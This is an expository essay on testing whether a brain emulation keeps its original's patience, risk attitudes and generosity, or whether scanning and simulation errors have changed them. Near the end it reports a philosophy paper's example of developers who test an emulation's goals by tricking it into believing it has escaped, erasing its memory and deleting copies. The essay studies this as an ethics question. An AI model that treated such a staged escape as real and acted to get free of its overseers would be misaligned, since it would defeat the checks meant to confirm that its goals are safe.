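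In a common model of careless choice, the chance of picking the preferred option is 1/(1 + e^(−D)), where D measures how much better that option is. Suppose Mara prefers 400 for certain to an even chance of 1,000 or nothing, and D is 3, so she takes the 400 about 95% of the time. If money is only a tenth as useful to her emulation, D falls to 0.3 and it takes the 400 only 57% of the time. A tester might conclude that the emulation has become much more willing to take risks, even though it still prefers the 400.

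The mistake would show up in questions where Mara preferred the gamble. She valued it at 375, so she would nearly always have chosen it over 300 for certain. A careless emulation would choose the gamble less often than she did, while a bolder one would choose it at least as often. Careless answers move closer to an even split whichever option Mara preferred, and they vary more from one session to the next.

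If money buys running time that the emulation badly needs, its answers may become more consistent than Mara's, and its gifts should shrink. Under the earlier formula for Mara's gift, doubling the value of money to the giver lowers the best gift from 30 to about 18, even though the giver cares just as much about the stranger. The change should depend on the form of payment. If both players received something that the emulation valued as much as Mara had, the gift should return to about 30.

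### Doubts about the test itself

An emulation may doubt that the tester will pay. Suppose it is certain that an immediate payment will arrive but thinks any later payment has a 10% chance of never arriving, however long the delay. With an underlying discount rate of 3.1%, it will appear to discount a payment due in one year at about 14.6% a year, and one due in ten years at only 4.2%. If the tester offers a choice between a payment in one year and a payment in two, the apparent rate returns to 3.1% because both payments are equally doubtful. An emulation that had become more impatient in general would still discount steeply between those two dates.

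The emulation may also doubt that its answers are private. Linssen and Koene warn that outsiders could read an emulation's memories and mental states comparatively easily, because all its neural activity would be accessible. A promise of anonymity might therefore reassure the emulation less than it reassured Mara, and it might give more to strangers than she did to look generous. If so, its self-ratings should also be more favorable than hers, especially on questions with an obviously admirable answer.

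Doubt about the other player has the opposite effect. Mara may have taken it for granted that the anonymous stranger was a person. An emulation in a simulated room has more reason to suspect a program, which would gain nothing from a gift. If it thinks the stranger is real with probability q, and gives a real stranger's welfare Mara's weight of 3/7, its best gift is

g = 100 × (3q/7) / (1 + 3q/7)

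The gift is 30 when q is 1 and about 18 when q is one half. It would also be about 18 if money were twice as valuable to the emulation. Gifts to other recipients can help distinguish the two explanations, because greater need for money should reduce all the emulation's gifts, while doubt should reduce only gifts to players who might not exist. In the trust game, the doubting emulation should also return little to a partner it suspects of being a program.

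A gift of 10 corresponds to a q of about 26%. An emulation that cut its gift from 30 to 10 could therefore be as generous as Mara but think the stranger was probably not there. If so, good evidence that the stranger exists should bring the gift back to about 30.

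## How copying errors alter the same measurements

If the emulation sees good evidence that the stranger exists and its gift still does not return to about 30, a copying error becomes a more likely explanation. Nobody has watched a human emulation go wrong, so the case for copying errors draws on what engineers know about faults in brain models and what doctors have seen when small changes occur in living brains.

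### Missing and false connections

Software that traces neurons through microscope images makes two kinds of mistake. A split error breaks one neuron into pieces, so the emulated cell loses every connection beyond the break. A merge error joins parts of different neurons and gives a cell connections it never had.

Zanichelli and colleagues point out that an axon (the fibre that carries a neuron's signals) 1 millimetre long runs through 50,000 images if each image covers 20 nanometres of depth. If the tracing software had a one-in-a-million chance of losing the axon at each image, it would break about 5% of such axons. With a one-in-100,000 chance, it would break about 39%. People can repair these errors, but proofreading just the local branches of one mouse pyramidal neuron, a type that is especially hard to trace, takes about 40 hours.

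The effect on behaviour depends on where the errors fall. Suppose the software misses 1% of synapses at random. A neuron with 10,000 synapses then loses about 100, give or take 10, so nearly every neuron loses about the same small share of its input and the network may work much as before. If the missing synapses all lie in one damaged slice, the emulation could lose most of a pathway. Linssen and Koene make the same point about rare errors, using memory as their main example. Neuroscientists think connections between neurons store memories, so missed synapses could erase or distort those memories, and the emulation would seem to have amnesia for events before the scan.

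Lost connections could also change values. According to *Interactions between decision-making and emotion in behavioral-variant frontotemporal dementia and Alzheimer's disease*, brain imaging links discounting to a core network of four regions. A broken pathway between any two of them might change Mara's discount rate, but nobody can yet predict from a list of missing synapses whether it would rise or fall.

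### Missing or wrongly set chemistry

The effect of a connection also depends on neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that change how strongly whole groups of neurons respond. Sandberg and Bostrom counted more than 200 of them in 2008 and thought modelling all their interactions was probably crucial, because neuromodulators affect mood, learning and perception. Zanichelli and colleagues report that brain models still largely omit them. The two designs they use to estimate computing needs also omit long-term changes in synapses and the influence of glia, non-neuronal cells that can excite or inhibit nearby neurons.

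Electron microscopes show little about a cell's receptors and ion channels, so modellers often have to infer their properties, for instance by adjusting the values in a simulated cell until its output matches recordings. Different combinations of values can produce similar output, so a simulated cell with the wrong combination might match every recording and still respond incorrectly when dopamine rises.

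Small chemical differences can affect thinking even among healthy people. Linssen and Koene cite a common variant of COMT, a gene for an enzyme that breaks down dopamine in the front of the brain. Researchers have linked the variant to better working memory. An emulation with a typical amount of the enzyme instead of Mara's might reason slightly better or worse than she did.

A chemical fault could also be mistaken for a belief. Suppose the fault makes every immediate reward 5% more attractive. Mara would give up 1,000 now for 1,050 in a year, but her emulation wants about 1,103, so its discount rate seems to have doubled to about 10%. It still discounts at 5% when choosing between payments in one year and in two, because neither is immediate. An emulation that doubted whether delayed payments would arrive would show the same pattern, so the tester would have to ask whether it had such doubts.

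### Numerical faults

A correct model can still give wrong results if the numerical method used to run it is too crude. The computer advances the simulated brain in small steps of time. Suppose a neuron's voltage fades to 36.8% of its initial value 10 milliseconds after an input. The simplest method multiplies the remaining voltage by 1 − Δ/10 at each step, where Δ is the step length in milliseconds.

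| Time step | Voltage remaining after 10 milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Exact answer | 36.8% |
| 0.1 milliseconds | 36.6% |
| 1 millisecond | 34.9% |
| 5 milliseconds | 25.0% |

With a coarse time step, the effect of a neuron's inputs fades too quickly. Better methods avoid this error, but coarse steps can cause others. If neurons can fire only at the end of a step, two cells that should fire 0.6 milliseconds apart may fire together, and a cell that receives both signals gets a stronger push than it should. Linssen and Koene warn that too large a step can artificially synchronize neurons' firing, an effect that gradually disappears as the step shrinks. Halving the step typically doubles the computation, so operators have a financial reason to keep it coarse.

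Nobody knows what artificial synchrony would do to patience or generosity. Since the same time step usually applies to the whole brain, the synchrony would probably affect attention, memory and speed of response before it changed any preferences. It could also coincide with a real change of circumstances. If an operator made an emulation run faster by using coarser time steps, its discount rate per calendar year might rise both because it experienced more time in each year and because its neurons no longer worked properly.

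### Dopamine drugs and impulse control

The brains of people with Parkinson's disease produce too little dopamine. Many patients take dopamine agonists, drugs that activate the brain's dopamine receptors, and some develop impulse control disorders such as compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or sexual behaviour. These patients are a useful comparison because the drug changes the brain's chemistry while leaving most of its wiring unchanged.

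Corvol (2018), in *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease*, reported that about 46% of patients developed an impulse control disorder over five years. The study followed 411 people who had had Parkinson's for five years or less when it began, according to MDedge's *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson's patients may be higher than thought*. The disorders were about four times as common among patients who had ever taken a dopamine agonist, with an uncertainty range of 1.8 to 10 times. Higher doses and longer treatment were each associated with more cases. Levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, was not strongly associated with the disorders. After patients stopped taking agonists, the disorders gradually went away.

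Doctors did not assign these drugs at random, so patients who took them may have differed in other ways. But the link with dose and the recovery afterwards make it more likely that the drugs were responsible. Other groups of patients show a similar pattern. *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) found signs of a disorder in 15.4% of 253 agonist users in Luxembourg and 6.9% of 217 other patients. Among 156 patients followed for two years, the disorders became more common in those taking agonists.

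Estimates of how common the problem is vary widely, probably because researchers use different questionnaires and time periods. *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, found at least one impulsive behaviour in about 45% of patients. Binge eating affected 23.2% and pathological gambling only 4.2%. The same chemical change can evidently affect different behaviours, and a test limited to gambles would miss most of its effects.

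The drugs also affect some people more than others. A Spanish study, *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, found impulse control disorders in 12.7% of 613 patients and 1.6% of 179 people without Parkinson's. Patients with these disorders more often had an impulsive personality before they became ill. A chemical error in an emulation might likewise exaggerate a trait the original already had, and the change would be easy to mistake for her own reaction to the news.

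The choice of dopamine agonist seems to affect the risk of impulse control disorders. *Impulse control and related behavioral disorders (ICRD) in Idiopathic Parkinson's Disease* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a study from Hong Kong, reports a lower risk with bromocriptine than with pramipexole or ropinirole. An emulation that represented dopamine as a single level, without distinguishing receptor types, might miss such differences.

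These studies make it plausible that a wrong dopamine setting could change how Mara's emulation handles money. But none of them measured how much the drugs changed a discount rate or the value placed on a gamble with stated odds, so they give no figure to compare with a shift from 5% to 3.2%.

### Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, helps people weigh the value of different options. Ciaramelli, De Luca and colleagues (2021), in *The role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in reward valuation and future thinking*, compared 12 people who had damage there with 41 healthy people. Participants made hypothetical choices between money now and more money after delays of up to ten years. The larger sum was about 100 or 2,000 dollars, or similar amounts in euros.

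The researchers scored patience from 0, for someone who gives delayed money no value, to 1, for someone who does not discount at all. Healthy people scored 0.39 for the small sums and 0.53 for the large ones. The eight patients whose damage did not reach the side of the frontal lobes scored 0.40 and 0.36. With small sums, they were about as patient as healthy people, but they lacked the usual extra patience with large ones. If Mara's baseline had covered only small sums, it could not have revealed such a fault.

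Cues to imagine a personal future event made both groups more patient. The average gain was 0.17 for people with damage to this region and 0.26 for healthy people, but the study was so small that this difference could easily be due to chance. People with the damage can therefore still change their choices in response to a new thought about the future. Similarly, an emulation that reacts sensibly to news about its backups may still have a fault in how it values rewards.

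A larger study suggests that damage in many parts of the brain can make people more impatient. In *Dorsomedial and ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions differentially impact social influence*, Su, Garvert and colleagues (2025) tested 33 people with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex, 17 with damage elsewhere and 71 healthy people. Both groups with damage discounted delayed rewards more steeply than the healthy group, and they did not differ significantly from each other. All three groups had similar scores for visual attention and executive function (planning and self-control), so impatience can increase without an obvious decline in these abilities.

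Participants then learned what two other people would choose, though both were simulated. Those with medial prefrontal damage moved further towards the impulsive person's choices than healthy people did. Su and colleagues linked this suggestibility to damage in an upper part of the region, and the preference for immediate rewards to damage in lower parts. Similar copying errors a few centimetres apart could therefore make one emulation impatient and another easily influenced by others.

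In both studies, damage made people less patient, whereas news about backups should make an emulation more patient. Such damage therefore explains a rise in Mara's discount rate better than a fall. But a copying error does not have to resemble an injury, because engineers can set a chemical level or a synapse's strength too high as well as too low.

Damage to the same region also affects choices about risk. Patients with this damage keep choosing the losing decks in the card game from the research on bodily feedback. *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia*, a review, describes how Bechara and colleagues tested three possible explanations: the patients might have been too attracted to rewards, indifferent to losses or insensitive to the future. In a modified game, the losses came at once and the rewards later. Patients still chose badly, although indifference to losses or a strong attraction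 to rewards should have helped them. This suggests insensitivity to the future, so an apparent change in attitude to risk may be a change in attitude to time.

Mara's gamble has stated odds, so betting on roulette is a closer comparison. In *Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Patients with Posterior Parietal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Injury*, Studer, Manes and colleagues (2013) tested 13 people with ventromedial damage, 13 with damage to the parietal cortex (towards the back of the brain) and 22 healthy volunteers. Both patient groups were worse than the volunteers at adjusting their bets.

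### Frontotemporal dementia and social behaviour

Behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia gradually erodes empathy and social behaviour, sometimes until relatives feel that the patient is a different person. *Prosocial deficits in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia relate to reward network atrophy* (Sturm, Perry and colleagues, 2017) compared the generosity of 20 patients with this disease, 15 with Alzheimer's disease and 39 healthy people. In nine of the task's 36 rounds, participants could let the experimenter beside them win money at no cost to themselves. The patients with frontotemporal dementia gave less than the healthy people. Those with Alzheimer's did not differ significantly from either group.

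Memory did not follow the same pattern. Asked to redraw a figure after ten minutes, patients with frontotemporal dementia scored 9.1 out of 17, not significantly below the healthy average of 11.9, while Alzheimer's patients scored only 3.7. An emulation could likewise remember the past fairly well but have lost some of Mara's generosity. However, the patients with frontotemporal dementia correctly named only 56 colours in a minute, compared with 88 for healthy people, so a speed test would have shown that something was wrong.

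Brain damage can accompany more generosity as well as less. Sturm and colleagues found that shrinkage in part of the right thalamus was associated with less giving, while shrinkage in the left ventral striatum was associated with more. If Mara's emulation gave a stranger 45 instead of 30, a copying error could still be the cause.

The disease also affects moral and social judgment. De Boer, van den Berg and colleagues (2024), in *Impairments in knowledge of social norms*, gave a questionnaire about acceptable behaviour to 34 patients, 96 carriers of a mutation for the disease who did not have full dementia, and 56 people without a mutation. The patients did worse than both the people without a mutation and the carriers without symptoms. They also more often applied norms too strictly. An emulation with a similar fault might condemn harmless behaviour as well as excuse bad behaviour.

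Patients with this dementia may be less generous yet too trusting. *Inappropriate trusting behaviour in dementia* identifies them as one of the two groups at highest risk of trusting people they should not. If Mara's emulation gave strangers less in the dictator game but sent them more in the trust game, a copying error would be a more plausible explanation than a response to news, since neither backups nor copies give it an obvious reason to do both. However, the evidence for reduced generosity and excessive trust comes from separate studies, neither of which used these games.

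### Comparing errors with responses to news

The table shows the pattern that each explanation most naturally predicts. These predictions draw on the clinical evidence and on reasoning about how the models work, because nobody has tested them on an emulation.

| | Response to news | Connection error | Chemical error | Time step too coarse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | After the emulation learns the news | From start-up | From start-up, possibly growing over months | From start-up, or when the operator changes the step |
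| Tasks affected | Those to which the news is relevant | Many if errors are scattered; few if one pathway is lost | Those that rely on the same chemical | Probably most |
| Link to stated beliefs | Choices follow beliefs | Usually none | Usually none | Usually none |
| What reverses it | Evidence that the news was false | Repairing the reconstruction | Correcting the setting | Restarting from a saved state with a finer step |
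| Memory and reaction time | Little change, apart from distraction | Memory gaps likely | Slower or faster responses possible | Changes in both likely |

Timing is useful only if the tester knows when the emulation learned what it is. An emulation that wakes without the original person's aching knee may guess before anyone tells it. The Parkinson's studies also show that a chemical change can take months or years to affect behaviour, so a late change in behaviour is not necessarily a response to learning this.

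Choices that follow from an emulation's stated beliefs are better evidence of legitimate change, but a copying error can alter those beliefs too. Checking whether a choice reverses once its suspected cause is removed can also mislead. If Mara's emulation panics over a false report that its backups have failed, it may stay cautious after learning the truth, as the original Mara might have. An emulation that has spent a year with the wrong dopamine setting may keep habits it learned in that time even after engineers correct the setting.

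A good copy can still lose some memories. Sandberg and Bostrom expect scanning to lose the brain's ongoing activity, which would probably cause amnesia for the period just before the scan. If Mara's emulation cannot remember the hour before her scan, we can infer little about its values from that.

### When an error looks sensible

A single wrong setting could produce few of the warning signs in the table. Suppose engineers cannot measure one of Mara's receptors, so they use the average for women her age. That setting is normal for a human, and the emulation's memory, speed and gifts all match hers. But the emulation is slightly less averse to risk. It values an even chance of 1,000 or nothing at 420 instead of 375, so it takes the gamble over a certain 400.

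By the earlier formula, Mara would have made the same choice if she had 2,625 to draw on instead of 1,500. A tester might reasonably conclude that the emulation was thinking of a larger sum, when it had actually acquired an average person's attitude to risk. Filling gaps with typical values would tend to make an emulation more ordinary than its original, and its choices would look sensible because many people choose that way.

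### Errors that appear later

Some copying errors alter how experience changes the emulation without changing its first answers. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that a model could probably ignore the growth of new neurons if it only had to stay faithful for a few days. Over months, though, neurons in a living brain grow and withdraw branches, which is probably important for learning. A model that omitted this branching might pass every test in its first week and then fail to develop as Mara would have.

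Rounding could cause a similar problem. Linssen and Koene note that some models store numbers in only 8 bits, which allows 256 values. If a synapse's strength can range from 0 to 1, neighbouring values are about 0.004 apart, and a computer that rounds to the nearest one discards any change smaller than 0.002. A dramatic event, such as a disaster, might still change the synapse, but a thousand small experiences that should each add 0.001 would leave it unchanged, so the emulation might never learn from years of ordinary kindness.

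A fault in how fear fades would also be hard to see at first. Suppose Mara's extra caution after a fright halves every month, but her emulation's takes ten months to halve. One week after a server failure, the emulation has 98% of its extra caution left, and Mara would have 85% of hers. Retest variation could hide that difference. After three months, the emulation has 81% left, and Mara would have about 13%.

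Zanichelli and colleagues warn that slight inaccuracies can also compound until a simulation diverges from the living brain, and Linssen and Koene think that running an emulation for a long time at too low a fidelity could damage it. Testing straight after the upload reduces the influence of the emulation's new life but would miss all these faults. By the time they appeared, months or years of new experiences could also explain the change.

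## Test designs that separate the two explanations

Testers can choose when an emulation learns what it is, how much it learns and which body it has. They can also start the same scan again and tell the new instance something different, which is impossible with a person. They can therefore vary one possible cause of a changed answer while holding others fixed.

### Testing straight after start-up

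Linssen and Koene suggest an early first test. If Mara's emulation has learned nothing new by then, it still has her beliefs, and its discount rate should still be about 5%. A large difference then would have to come from copying errors, the new body or the shock of waking up.

Testers could measure the shock by rehearsing the test before the scan. Staff would sedate Mara several times, wake her in the test room each time and ask her the questions. Her answers would show how much grogginess and a strange room alter her choices.

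Rehearsals would also help if the emulation might otherwise guess what it is. After five rehearsals, an emulation that wakes in the same room can't be sure it isn't in a sixth. If the staff never say which session will include the scan, Mara will have had the same doubt during the rehearsals. She and her emulation would then answer with similar uncertainty, and nobody would have to lie to either of them.

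These tests require a simulated room and body good enough to pass for the real ones, including the ache in Mara's knee. Testers would also have to repeat the tests later to catch faults that develop slowly.

### Mara's discount rate before and after disclosure

Researchers can test Mara's emulation just before and just after disclosure, when it learns that it is an emulation. This gives two discount rates in addition to her baseline. Copying errors, the emulation's body and the shock of waking can all affect the change from the baseline to the first test. The change from the first test to the second mostly reflects disclosure, because the same copy takes both tests in the same body. A fault that raises every answer by the same amount does not affect this second change.

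Suppose the difference between two of Mara's sessions has a standard deviation of 1 point. About two-thirds of such differences are smaller than 1 point, and about one in 20 is larger than 2. The testers expect the emulation's rate to stay at 5% before disclosure, then fall by 1.9 points to 3.1% as its hazard drops from 2% to 0.1%.

| Baseline | Before disclosure | After disclosure | Most likely explanation |
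|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 4% | Accurate copy that responds to the news |
| 5% | 11% | 9% | Copying error, with a normal response to the news |
| 5% | 5% | 12% | Faithful change, if the emulation has reason to believe its hazard is 9% |
| 5% | 7% | 5% | Copying error hidden by the response to the news |

With rates of 5, 6 and 4, the rise from 5 to 6 before disclosure is within Mara's usual variation, and the later fall from 6 to 4 is almost exactly as predicted. A copy that responds to the news as predicted is about seven times as likely to show a fall of that size as one that ignores it. This is fairly good evidence that the copy is responding as predicted, though a copying error of half a point could easily go unnoticed.

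With rates of 5, 11 and 9, the emulation's rate is 6 points too high before it hears the news. A pure time preference of 9 points instead of 3 would explain both later answers, since 9 + 2 = 11 and 9 + 0.1 = 9.1. The emulation seems to respond to the news as Mara would have, but it starts out less patient than she was. Before attributing this to a copying error, testers should check whether the emulation had already guessed that it was an emulation and become frightened.

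With rates of 5, 5 and 12, the final answer is 8.9 points above the prediction. But the testers predicted the emulation's beliefs as well as its choices, and they may have been wrong only about the beliefs. If the emulation thinks it has a 9% chance of being switched off each year, adding Mara's 3 points of pure time preference gives 12. The testers would then need to find out why it believes this. A contract clause allowing the operator to close unprofitable emulations would be a good reason. If the emulation instead puts that chance at 0.1%, most of the rise is unexplained, and a fault that appears only after disclosure becomes a serious possibility.

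With rates of 5%, 7% and 5%, the emulation was 2 points too high before disclosure and is still 1.9 points above the predicted 3.1%, which a simple before-and-after comparison would miss. If the sessions vary independently, retest variation would produce an average gap this large only about once in 40 cases. That is suspicious but not conclusive, especially since the two later rates are each only a point higher than in the sequence 5%, 6% and 4%.

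More sessions would help. With four baseline sessions, four emulation sessions before disclosure and four after, the same average gap would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 cases. Restarting the emulation from one saved state to get those sessions would help less, because every restart begins with whatever mood Mara was in on the day of the scan.

### Scoring against a person's own consistency

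How we interpret all four series depends on how consistent Mara is. Researchers who use language models to imitate real people have faced the same problem. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and had a model answer survey questions as each of them would. Two weeks later, they asked the participants the same questions again.

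The participants repeated their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. In the study's current version, models given the interviews and other survey answers matched the participants' answers 72.8% of the time, which is 92% of the participants' own rate. In the original 2024 version, that ratio was about 85%.

A ratio like this can make a copy look better than it is. Giving everyone the most common answer would have been right 59.3% of the time. The participants' own consistency was 20.2 points higher than that, and the models' accuracy was 13.5 points higher, or about two-thirds of the same gain. In economic games, including the dictator and trust games, the models' average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.21 for the participants' own retest and 0.28 for predicting the group average for everyone.

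Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) retested 2,058 people in *Twin-2K-500* and put their self-consistency at 81.7%. But the study measured discount rates, risk aversion and dictator-game gifts only once, so the retest can't show how much answers to those questions vary. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) describes a later evaluation using the same participants, in which a model given a person's full record scored 74.8% and a model told nothing about the person scored 73.4%. A model can apparently be highly accurate without capturing much about the individual.

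The same problem arises with averages. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) found that these twins could reproduce the average result of an experiment while revealing little about who differed from it. Shuffling the predictions among the participants would leave the average unchanged. A company that had emulated 100 people might show that their discount rates fell by 1.9 points on average, as predicted, even if the wrong people had become more patient. Testers should therefore compare Mara's emulation with Mara herself rather than relying on the group average.

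Researchers should also score the emulation against the answer predicted for its situation. Park and colleagues' participants had little reason to change their minds over two ordinary weeks, but an emulation that has been told what it is has a very good reason to change its mind.

### Asking the original for a prediction

The prediction of 1.9 comes from a formula, and Mara might predict her own choice more accurately. Before the scan, testers could ask her what she would choose if she woke up as an emulation. Her answer would reflect things the formula leaves out, such as a lifelong distrust of companies that promise to look after her.

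However, people often misjudge their own reactions. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people overestimate how strongly and for how long an event will affect their feelings, an error known as impact bias. People also tend to assume they will keep wanting what they want now, as when hungry shoppers buy too much food. These errors mostly concern feelings and everyday wants, so they don't show how far Mara would misjudge her discount rate. But the academic experts who forecast the results of the Italian survey on longevity greatly overestimated how much people would respond to news about life expectancy, and Mara might do the same.

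Testers could estimate how accurately the original person predicts changes in her own preferences by asking her to predict the effects of smaller upheavals, such as an operation or a house move, and testing her afterwards. Suppose she predicted three changes and each turned out half as large as she expected. If she then predicted that becoming an emulation would lower her discount rate by 1.9 points, a fall of about 0.95 points would be a better estimate. Three cases are very few, though, and moving house is very different from becoming an emulation.

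It would help to ask Mara separately how likely she would think she was to be switched off and what she would choose if she thought the chance was 9%. The second question is easier because it concerns only her preferences given a stated risk. If her emulation's rates were 5, 5 and 12, she might have answered the second question exactly right despite being badly wrong on the first.

The emulation will also remember what Mara predicted and may try to match it. Testers could ask her for predictions on a random half of the questions. If the emulation's answers moved towards her expectations only on that half, the predictions would be influencing them.

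### Recording reactions as well as answers

Mara's actual reactions to news would be better evidence than her predictions. *Measuring Human Behavior Through Controlled Perturbations* (2026) argues that a model of a person's behaviour can fit old data without capturing what produced those data. It proposes judging the model by how it responds to changes its builders did not use to fit it.

For Mara, this means adding some changes to the baseline tests. Before the scan, a tester could truthfully announce that each delayed payment now has a 5% chance per year of being cancelled. A perfectly consistent person's discount rate would rise by about 5 percentage points. Suppose Mara's rises by only 3, because she never quite believes that bad luck will happen to her. After the scan, the tester makes the same announcement to the emulation. Its rate should also rise by about 3 points, whatever rate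 it started from.

This test compares one observed reaction with another, which few other designs can do. It can also check how experience changes a person, not just the answers that person gave on one day. But engineers must not see Mara's reactions while adjusting the emulation. Testers must also assume that a copy that reacts correctly to small pieces of news will react correctly to an enormous one.

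### Assigning instances to different news or bodies

Testers could start eight instances from Mara's scan, tell four of them, chosen at random, that they have reliable backups, and tell the other four later. All eight have the same copying errors, so any difference beyond chance between the two groups' choices comes from learning about the backups.

A few instances are enough. If the difference between two of Mara's sessions has a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard deviation for a single session is about 0.7. The difference between two groups of four would then have a standard error of about 0.5, so an effect of 1.9 points should stand out. Assigning bodies at random in the same way would show whether, for example, the absence of hunger had changed the emulation's patience. The groups must have no contact, unless the news being tested is that other copies exist.

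Random assignment shows what the news does to this emulation but not what it would have done to Mara. A fault in how the emulation responds to news would affect all four instances that heard it. For example, if damage had made the emulation unusually trusting, its discount rate would fall when Mara's would not have, and the experiment would measure that fall accurately without revealing the fault.

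Testers can also vary the copying while keeping the news the same. Linssen and Koene point out that operators can easily run alternative versions of a model with different time steps or numerical precision. If halving the time step lowered an emulation's rate before disclosure from 11% to 5%, the cause would almost certainly be numerical. But these comparisons can't reveal an omission that all the versions share, such as a receptor that nobody measured.

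### Belief in resets and actual resets

Testers could also use emulations in the experiment on resets that Brunet has planned for AI personality clones.

Each agent has a record of its money, standing promises and relationships. Events must change this record, and the agent must take it into account when choosing. Half the agents believe that an operator can reset them, and the other half believe that nobody can. Within each half, the operator secretly undoes what happens to some agents and leaves the consequences in place for the rest.

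| | Operator undoes consequences | Operator leaves consequences in place |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent believes it can be reset** | Least cautious | Less cautious, though losses may teach it care |
| **Agent believes it cannot be reset** | Cautious, though its losses disappear | Most cautious |

The table applies Brunet's prediction that an agent's caution will depend on its beliefs and its record. But an operator who undoes a loss also changes the record, so agents whose losses disappear may take more risks simply because they have more money. To test whether hidden resets alone have an effect, researchers would have to compare agents with similar records.

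The experiment could distinguish between two causes of carelessness in Mara's emulation. If the carelessness depended on what the emulation believed, it would be a response to new information. If it appeared only after actual resets, regardless of what the emulation believed or owned, testers should suspect that the restoring process was damaging the emulation. Neither result would show whether Mara herself would have become careless. Brunet recommends measuring the original person repeatedly over a period as long as the experiment. This would at least show how much Mara's caution normally varies.

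### Restoring the old circumstances

If new circumstances caused a change, restoring the old ones might reverse it. Suppose Mara's emulation has become more patient in a body without hunger. The operator could give it a detailed simulation of her old body for a week, then return it to the new one, and repeat the cycle several times. If its discount rate rose each time in the old body and fell each time in the new one, the pattern would be hard to explain by gradual damage or other events in those weeks.

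But a copying error might appear only in the new body. For example, the emulated brain might handle ordinary hunger signals correctly but malfunction when they are missing. Returning it to the old body would then restore the original choices, just as it would for an accurate copy. Testers would need separate evidence that people who aren't hungry make the same choices as the emulation.

If the old choice does not return, the result is also ambiguous, because the original Mara might have stayed cautious after a danger had passed. Restoring her old circumstances, such as her body and running speed, also does not remove the emulation's knowledge that it is an emulation.

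The operator could remove that knowledge by restarting the emulation from a state saved before disclosure. A fault present from the start would remain, while an effect of the news should disappear. However, the restart would also remove any damage that had built up since the state was saved, so a recovery would not show whether the news or the damage had caused the change. Repeating the same period without disclosure would help distinguish the two, since only the damage should return.

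### Testing a surviving original

If scanning ever leaves the brain intact, Mara could keep taking the tests alongside her emulation. They would live through the same events, so if a banking crisis made both less patient, nobody would need to look for a copying error.

A stronger version would test Mara and the emulation before either knew which one it was. Each would wake in what seemed to be the same room, which Mara would see through a headset. The tester would truthfully tell each that it was equally likely to be the original or the emulation. Each would then face an average hazard of about 1.05%, halfway between 2% and 0.1%. Adding 3 points of pure time preference, each should discount next year's payment at about 4.05%.

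If Mara answered 4% and her emulation answered 8%, the news could not explain the difference, because both had received it. The testers would have observed the original's choice in this one situation rather than estimated it, and they would not have lied. The body is again a problem, since Mara might recognise her own aching knee or feel the weight of the headset. A passing difference in mood could also affect the answers, so the pair would need several sessions.

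Comparing Mara with her emulation becomes less useful once she learns that she has a copy and the emulation learns that it is one, because they lead different lives from then on. A year later, Mara's choices would show how her own life had changed her, which may differ from how an accurate emulation would have changed in other circumstances.

### Comparing brain activity

An emulation could give the right answer for the wrong reasons, and recordings of brain activity might reveal this. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend checking a model against recorded activity that its builders did not use to fit it, and testing how the model responds to controlled disturbances.

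Testers could record Mara's brain as she hears tones, sees pictures and receives brief electrical stimulation, and withhold some of the recordings from the engineers. They would later give the emulation the same inputs and compare its responses with the recordings. News about backups should hardly affect the brain's first response to a tone, so a clear difference in that response would suggest a copying error. This comparison would not depend on the emulation's honesty or its memory of the earlier test. Testers should still make it before the emulation hears about the backups, since fear and distraction can alter brain activity.

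Wiley (2018), in *From Brain Preservation to Reconstruction*, reports that Koene proposed a "neural fingerprint", an objective measurement of brain structure or function that identifies an individual. Koene suggested using it together with behavioural tests taken before the brain was preserved, but left open how closely two fingerprints would have to match. A neural fingerprint might also distinguish Mara from everyone alive yet miss a change in her patience, just as an ordinary fingerprint identifies a person without revealing their character.

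Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings of single cells to cover only a limited part of large brains for the foreseeable future. Linssen and Koene also warn that the links between activity at different scales may be impossible to work out. Testers could find that certain neurons fire 10% too often and still not know whether this makes the emulation impatient. Brain recordings are therefore more useful for detecting that a copy is faulty than for explaining a particular choice.

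### Withholding the truth and starting instances for tests

Several of these tests require keeping an emulation ignorant for a while, and some require it to believe something false. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) discuss such practices using the example of Emma, an imaginary emulation whose developers want to make sure her goals are safe. They trick her into thinking she has escaped, erase her memory when she makes choices they dislike, and delete many of her copies. Bradley and Saad list ten ways this treatment plausibly wrongs her, including deception and wrongful destruction.

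Emma's developers build her from the scans of thousands of people and alter her until she behaves as they want, whereas Mara's testers only want to know whether the copy is accurate. Mara can also agree to the tests in advance, as patients in a drug trial agree not to be told whether they are receiving a placebo, and her emulation will remember agreeing.

But the emulation has to live with the agreement, and it can't withdraw from a test it doesn't know is happening. Brunet wants the people being cloned to have the right to withdraw their consent, and the emulation has at least as strong a claim to that right. Testers could limit the undisclosed period to a day and promise to answer truthfully if the emulation asked what it was. Some tests would then end early, and testers would lose data on the emulations that were quickest to guess.

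Deception can also distort the results. An emulation that has just learned that its operator lied has good reason to doubt the operator's promises about backups, so the rise from 5% to 12% might be a response to the lie rather than to being an emulation. Rehearsals and the test with a surviving original avoid this problem because they rely on uncertainty that the participants know about and accept.

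Starting instances only for a test raises a different objection. According to *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, some supporters of brain emulation believe that each branch immediately becomes a distinct person, and that ending it would be a death. On that view, a tester who starts eight instances to measure a discount rate and then ends seven of them has killed seven people. Someone who thinks Mara survives equally well in any of the eight would see a much smaller loss, mostly of one afternoon's memories.

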